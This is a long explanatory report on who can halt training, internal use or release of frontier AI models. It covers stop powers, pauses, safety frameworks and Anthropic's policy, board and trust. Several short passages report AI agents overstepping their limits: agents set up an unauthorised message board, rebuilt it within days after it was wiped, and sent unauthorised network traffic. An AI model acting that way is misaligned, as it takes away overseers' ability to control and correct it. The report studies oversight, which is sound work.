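# Who can stop the training or release of a frontier AI model

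## What can be stopped, and what powers are involved

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model takes months and a very large amount of computing hardware. It produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the company then runs for its own staff, for customers, or for both. Somebody may have reason to stop this process at several points, for example if a test shows that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or if agents (models that act through tools such as browsers and command lines) start doing things nobody asked for.

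Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release without anyone else's consent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control inside AI companies, excludes from its definition anyone who can influence the decision only by recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns.

### From the first training run to a model on sale

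Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A company can stop it before it begins by not launching the job. The company loses some use of chips it has already bought or reserved, but no new model exists yet to leak or misbehave. This is also when the company knows least about the model, so a decision not to start rests on a forecast. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests testing earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size.

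Stopping a training run once it has started means ending the job on the cluster. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of pretraining systems, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. It lists human intervention, such as to adjust a training setting, among the ordinary causes of interruption. Engineers save checkpoints to prepare for all such interruptions. According to *LayerCheck* (2026), a checkpoint holds the model's weights, any optimizer state (quantities, such as momentum, that the training algorithm uses to compute its next update) and the configuration files the job needs to resume.

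Meta's training of Llama 3 405B shows how routine interruption is. The run used 16,384 GPUs and failed 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Checkmate* that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure loses 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average. That is fifteen minutes of work for the whole cluster, because a failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints. A deliberate stop can lose less, because the operators can save a checkpoint first.

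Pausing a training run delays it and may leave the hardware idle. At the cloud prices that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, roughly $9 to $11 per GPU-hour, an idle cluster of that size would cost about $3.5 million to $4.3 million a day, unless the company found other work for it. Restarting also takes time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, gives a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Those figures come from hardware faults, which somebody has to diagnose, so restarting after a planned pause should take no longer. Most training pauses are therefore reversible, and the serious objection to a long one is the delay.

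In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, which comes later in training, the model attempts tasks and the training system rewards success. Rollout workers run copies of the model, while learners update the weights from the results. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that workers and learners hold different states and may advance out of step, so a recovery has to bring them back into agreement. It also describes RobustRL, a system that lets unaffected rollout workers keep generating while the learner recovers. This is sensible after a hardware fault but could be the wrong behaviour in a safety stop, because in a run on agent tasks the rollout workers are the copies that act, and an instruction that halts only the learner leaves them running.

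Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described governance of this stage as apparently absent. Stopping internal deployment means cutting off access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, explains that this can work even on a model that resists, because the model only emits requests and ordinary software carries them out. Whoever controls that software can revoke a credential, close an account or sever a connection.

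The halt may still be incomplete, because tasks an agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent can remain in effect. Agents can also undo a partial measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had set up without permission, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. A halt also deprives the company of the model's help with its own work, which may include developing the next model.

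A company can hold back a public release simply by not opening access, though it forgoes revenue and may lose ground to competitors. If it releases the model through an interface such as an API, the weights stay on machines under its control and it can close access later. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall them, so the last useful moment to stop is before publication. The UK government classes open release as irreversible deployment and advises small or reversible releases first.

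For a model already on sale, the developer has more choices than on and off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out a range:

- blocking particular users, or keeping access only for approved ones
- capping the number of requests
- filtering outputs or removing features such as tool use
- prohibiting high-stakes applications
- withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, or destroying it

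Withdrawing a released model also harms people other than its developer. Applications built on the model break, and in some industries a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that customers have built into their own products. Large-scale withdrawal is still possible. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government directive, then restored them in stages.

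### Boards, executives and the five powers

A chief executive runs a company from day to day and can ordinarily tell any employee to stop any work. The board of directors, which shareholders usually elect, appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. It acts by vote. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles part of the board's business and has only the powers that the board or the company's founding documents give it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both take this form. It allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to halt any particular model.

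Within such a structure a person or body may hold any of five powers over a stop:

- To advise is to recommend and no more. Under California's refinery rules, which Perez describes, any employee may recommend shutting down a unit because of a safety hazard.
- To approve is to give the yes that work needs before it can proceed. In one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on a recommendation to deploy.
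- To veto is to block a decision that someone else has made. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown.
- To order a stop is to halt work already under way. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory.
- To dismiss is to remove the person who decides. A board can replace a chief executive who refuses to hold back a release.

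After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California wrote refinery rules that address the gap between seeing a hazard and having the authority to order a shutdown. The employee who sees the hazard may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. AI companies have a similar gap, since the engineer who reads the logs is seldom the executive who can end the run. Dismissing that executive changes who decides next, but the run continues until the successor acts. Formal authority also proves little by itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

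### What happens when nobody acts

An approval point is a stage that work may not pass until a named person or body approves it. If the approver is ill, undecided or waiting for more test results, the work stays on hold. With a power to issue a stop order, by contrast, the work continues until someone notices a problem, decides to stop it and gives the order.

Perez gives two examples of how much this matters. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. In aviation, pilots whose landing approach is unstable are supposed to abandon it and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. The riders and pilots all had the means and the permission to act. There is no obvious reason why a researcher watching an expensive training run should find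 it easier to intervene than a pilot does, although the settings are very different.

Approval points are limited because they exist only where someone has put them. A pretraining run may pass one at the start and then continue for months. The UK government suggests evaluating the model at checkpoints set in advance and using the results to decide whether to pause or adjust the run. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless a person renews it, so that continued operation would require repeated approval.

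A company can also have a shutdown start without waiting for a person to act. In many process plants, the process shuts down automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit or when power or signal is lost. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and manual triggers for dangers that no threshold was set to detect.

### Safety frameworks

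Developers write many of their approval points into a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025.

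Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company names a capability threshold, such as meaningful help with building a biological weapon, tests its models against it, and commits to having certain safeguards in place once a model reaches it. If the safeguards fall short, development should pause until they are good enough, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development.

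Someone still has to apply a condition for stopping a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a policy in which the company promises that "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The evaluators scored the policy at 75% for its go/no-go procedure and at zero for a management risk committee, since they found no mention of one. Campos and colleagues propose assigning each risk to a named owner, having the board oversee senior management's decisions, and adding an independent audit function that can challenge both.

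Perez examined the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and a Microsoft standard, and found that none provides for halting a model already running. This is compatible with METR's count if most of the halting clauses are promises not to take the next step. Meta's promise to stop development when it cannot mitigate a critical risk is closer to a stop order.

### The five steps of a stop

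Stopping work already under way takes five steps. In detection, somebody notices a dangerous event or result and understands what it means. In escalation, the news reaches a person with the power to act. That person then makes a decision, and in execution the operators end the jobs, revoke the credentials or close the service. The fifth step is restart, if the work resumes at all. Response time runs from the dangerous event or result to the moment the work has stopped:

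response time = detection + escalation + decision + execution

Any of the four can make up most of the total delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A faster way to shut the agents down would not have helped during those two months. How long escalation and decision take depends on who can be reached and whether they must meet. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a security team takes the matter to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting before anyone restricts the model. Execution can be quick for a training job but takes longer for a commercial service if hospitals or utilities need a fallback.

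The procedure for restarting a run does not add to response time, but it affects how willing people are to stop the run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project in the United States, would let any member of staff who fears imminent and extreme harm trigger an initial halt. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior sign-off. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. Because restarting would need approval and the initial halt would not, a delay in approval would keep the run off. A junior employee who halted the run by mistake would cause only a short interruption.

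## Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times. This section describes version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this version, two people decide whether a model's risks are acceptable: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Another revision may follow. In November Anthropic told investors that it was considering changes to preserve human control over frontier development, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

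### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

The two decide on the basis of a Risk Report, a published assessment of the company's models and of its reasons for proceeding with them. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, in these steps:

1. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually consults trusted outsiders as well.
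3. The report and the criticism go to the CEO and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.
4. The two send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who elect most of the board.

The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose similar risks. Otherwise, they learn of the decision after the CEO and RSO have made it.

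Internal critics can only advise the CEO and RSO, who can approve a plan despite the criticism but cannot keep the criticism from the board. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review of the report's misalignment assessment, written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic used to have to show the complete final report to all staff with regular clearance. Since version 3.4, it has had to show it to only 200 employees at minimum, and everyone else with regular clearance sees a lightly redacted copy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's headcount in September at about 5,300, so 200 is less than 4% of employees.

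Outside reviewers usually comment after the CEO and RSO have already decided. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold (explained below) and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to hold the external review before the board's.

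Anthropic may also start using a model internally between two Risk Reports. If it concludes that the model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated R&D risks than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

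### What the RSO can refuse

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO, without limiting the job to them:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed
- approving "relevant" development or deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources
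- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

Under the second duty, the RSO can hold up a plan by withholding approval, at least if the plan counts as a "relevant" decision, a word Anthropic does not define. The policy does not give the RSO the power to order a stop. A run that began with approval needs no second approval to continue, so an RSO who became alarmed halfway through would have to persuade the CEO, or rule under the sixth duty that the run no longer complied. The text could be read to allow such a ruling, but it would be a weak basis for ending a run against the CEO's wishes.

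Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The phrase "the CEO and RSO" most naturally means that both must agree, which would give each a veto over a new plan. But the RSO is an employee, and a chief executive can ordinarily overrule or replace employees. The policy includes no protection against dismissal and no procedure for taking a dispute to the board.

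The channel for reporting breaches has a similar gap. Staff may report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO's own conduct must go to at least one director. No such rule covers complaints about the chief executive, though the board receives quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

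Anthropic does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the policy. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan would understand the evidence better than most compliance officers, but he would also be judging, and might have to refuse, research that he helps to lead as chief science officer.

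### How the duty to pause changed

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, set up AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow the safety procedures.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to put in place. If the missing safeguard was security, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least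 as capable as that one until the required security standard was met.

Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the CEO and RSO already approved or rejected the report arguing that a new model fell short of a dangerous capability threshold, as a commenter explained in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. If they found that a model had crossed the threshold, the policy required a set response.

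Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed most of that. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause and the rewrite as the most significant so far. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

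Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. The timing is consistent with a critic's view that Anthropic removed a safeguard shortly before it would have been needed. It is also consistent with the argument, available to Anthropic, that precise thresholds with automatic consequences no longer worked because it was harder to tell whether a model had crossed them.

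In April, version 3.1 stated that the company remains free to impose pauses "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Anthropic called this a clarification, since version 3.0 had not forbidden pauses. Its leaders can therefore still order a pause, but they have much less obligation to do so than before.

### A rival close behind

The remaining obligation, in Appendix A of the policy, depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated R&D, which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI.

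Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also do so if AI progress ran at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

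Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has already had to make this judgement. On 10 November 2026 it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it thought, but was not certain, that this particular model had not met the threshold.

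The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When a result is this close, the conclusion depends heavily on who decides.

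Suppose that Anthropic has such a model and that a rival is three months behind. What Appendix A requires depends on what Anthropic knows about the competition:

| What Anthropic knows | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
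| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying until it does |
| A competitor is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | No delay required |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

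The first row does not apply if a rival is three months behind. If that rival and every other competitor can show that their models are safe, Anthropic must delay until it can do the same. If the rival is careless or secretive, Anthropic does not have to delay. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about competition, but it means that the duty is weakest when the rest of the industry is most dangerous. The third row also looks like the usual case. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has written that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

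Anthropic's plan for this threshold still includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of sabotage. The company also promises internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026 for its chemical and biological safeguards. The company must report on all these measures, subject to review by at least one disinterested outsider. It has not made any of them a condition for continuing to train.

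The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to continue. Anthropic does not specify who makes the judgement about rivals, but writes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the same two people probably make that judgement too.

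The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may also have to decide whether marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in their case. If it does, the board and the Trust must approve the decision. If not, the decision stays with the two of them. When a rival is close behind, an obvious argument is that the rival will build the model anyway, so the decision should normally go to the board. An RSO who wanted a stop would have good grounds for insisting that it go there.

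Appendix A refers to a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop". The November determination, a finding about the expected pace of research, does not identify such a model, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the duties in Appendix A have begun to apply.

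### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic argues against unilateral pauses on the grounds that several companies contribute to the total risk, so if one stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence other developers. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

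In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

The argument is strongest if rivals would move at the same speed whatever Anthropic did. Its leaders do not quite believe that, because their "race to the top" strategy relies on competitors copying Anthropic's good practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company at the frontier also pushes its competitors to race for capability. If so, a pause by Anthropic would slow them somewhat. He also reads Amodei as admitting that a company can lead by example from second place, which would make falling behind matter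 less.

Lifland disagrees more fundamentally. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. So he, like Amodei, makes a long pause depend on what competitors do. They disagree largely about who should move first and whether making AI safe will take many years.

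Critics of version 3.0 object that a promise binds nobody if the company can delete it when it becomes inconvenient. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the pause as the only commitment in the first policy that bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The earlier text warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

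In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to, although he exempts Karnofsky himself. The old promise may have had no legal force, but people relied on it when they decided how far to trust Anthropic. Karnofsky's defence is accurate about the policy's text, but it doesn't address that reliance, and the same defence would apply to whatever the company promises next.

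Smaller revisions show how Anthropic uses its freedom to change the policy. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the testing worse. Version 2.2 stopped requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Version 3.4 narrowed the automated R&D threshold to exclude cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and four months after narrowing the threshold, it announced that it had met it. That announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic moves its thresholds to avoid ever reaching them.

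The CEO and RSO still face some procedural limits. They propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text with a list of changes, but it may do so on the day the text takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

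Anthropic can also reply that it has held models back without being obliged to. It kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months as a result. It also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safeguards are ready. Even so, the delays are reasonable evidence that the present leaders will accept some loss for safety. A binding rule would matter more under less willing leaders, or if the loss were much greater.

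### A chief executive who answers for revenue

Amodei approves the Risk Report, runs the business whose models it assesses, and sits on the board that supervises him. He is also one of seven co-founders who together control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The co-founders cannot use that share to vote on the directors whom the Trust elects. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors put safety ahead of profit, but they have no formula for how much revenue to give up for a given reduction in risk.

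Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast but totaled $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, with $16.8 billion of that in the last three months. A long halt to new models would threaten the growth it needs to pay for the contracts. It could still pay during a short halt, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

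The prospectus links the business more directly to the risk. Mowshowitz reads it as basing the company's plan on AI that improves AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately selling the same technology to investors as a competitive advantage (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). What Anthropic said in private is hard to check, but the public prospectus is enough to show the conflict, because investors are paying for AI that improves AI, a capability that Anthropic's policy treats as a reason for much stronger safeguards.

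Financial incentives do not always discourage caution. Nine days before its shares began trading, when a misleading prospectus would have carried legal risk, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the announcement may explain little of the rise. Investors at least did not punish the six-week delay, but how they would react to a six-month delay is still unknown.

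Amodei answers doubts about his motives by listing choices that cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and sees no scheme behind the choices, but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. Even a sincere chief executive would have a conflict of interest, because if he believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, he has a safety argument for almost every decision that also raises revenue.

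Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in the company, and neither may the individual reviewers or their superiors. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify them. The policy contains no such conflict-of-interest test for the CEO and the RSO, who decide whether to act on the report, and no rule for when they should step aside.

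## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board of directors can overrule Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board has authority over the whole company, so a majority of directors could order a training run to stop, although the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out no procedure for doing so. It can also dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors but cannot give orders to anyone inside the company.

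### One share that elects most of the board

A public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but its stockholders normally still choose the directors, and most stockholders want a return. Anthropic created the Trust to choose some of the directors instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as the company's main addition to the usual public benefit corporation structure. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the Trust's power to elect and remove directors would grow as time passed and the company raised more money.

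A pseudonymous forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists the seven board seats as they stood on 7 October 2026, before the stock market listing:

- two elected by common stockholders, and held by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president
- one elected by investors with preferred stock, and held by Yasmin Razavi
- four elected by the Trust, three of them held by Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth vacant

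The Trust's best-documented use of its power is the appointment of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced the appointment on 14 April 2026, it said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust had really elected a majority and answered "Kinda". There is some reason to doubt that the Trust appointed Liddell, since the announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust, and loops inferred its role by elimination.

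Directors elected by the Trust also held a majority of the filled seats only briefly. Jay Kreps, another of these directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to halt a training run and the other three had not, the run would have continued.

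### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors themselves, although the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules. In Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four trustees appear as of 26 October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
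- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hoped for a senior job at Anthropic would have a reason to avoid quarrelling with its chief executive, even without owning any shares, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he went easy on the company as a trustee.

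Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work, although Anthropic lists it among the fields trustees should come from. In the Trust's defence, Stubbs has spent his career judging difficult evidence, and Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees can also ask outside experts to review a Risk Report, but they would still depend on others to tell them when a technical result was alarming enough to justify opposing management.

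### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus (Form S-1) that the company filed on 26 October, the Trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board, and its Class T share has no expiry date. The listing also created a new class of stock that gives the founders control over most other stockholder votes.

Class F consists of a single share with 50.1% of the votes, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Selling more Class A shares to the public does not dilute its voting power. The founders' share also decides the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Investors with preferred stock used to elect one director, but under the prospectus the Trust and the founders' company elect the whole board between them (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

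The founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Their holdings, published in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a separate charitable fund, has about half as many (846.8 million), which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company, so the founders hold roughly 10%.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need two of the other five for a majority. If no majority forms, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also a founder. If he still has that post, both people who approve Risk Reports also help choose the directors outside the Trust's control.

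The founders could lose control of Anthropic if at least five of them leave. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment. The two periods total about a year and a half. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that.

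A dispute between the Trust and the chief executive would also be harder to keep private now. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director or chief executive has left. Directors would have to expect news of a dismissal to lower the share price and possibly lead to lawsuits. But publicity might also help the trustees, since a chief executive would have to explain publicly why he had resisted a safety stop.

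### Who can change or end the Trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. From this, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. The Voting Agreement, which is also unpublished, might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

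According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a limited set of special matters. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Public stockholders have no comparable power. Staff who have promised to give away much of their wealth could therefore decide a serious dispute between the founders and the Trust. They might care more about safety than ordinary investors do, but they also work for the chief executive.

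The power to overrule the trustees is a real weakness if they want to stop a training run that the founders and most employees support. It also has a reasonable purpose, because without it five people who choose their own successors could control most of the board indefinitely, even if they became reckless or incompetent. The founders need employee support to use this power, which protects the Trust from a chief executive acting alone, but that protection is weaker in a company whose staff largely agree with their leaders.

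### The Trust's rights under the safety framework

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust has the following rights:

- regular briefings on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses
- a copy of each Risk Report, with the decision and the internal criticism, after the CEO and RSO have approved it
- an external review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests one
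- approval of the outside reviewers Anthropic selects
- consultation before the board approves changes to the policy
- approval of a Risk Report, together with the board, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead

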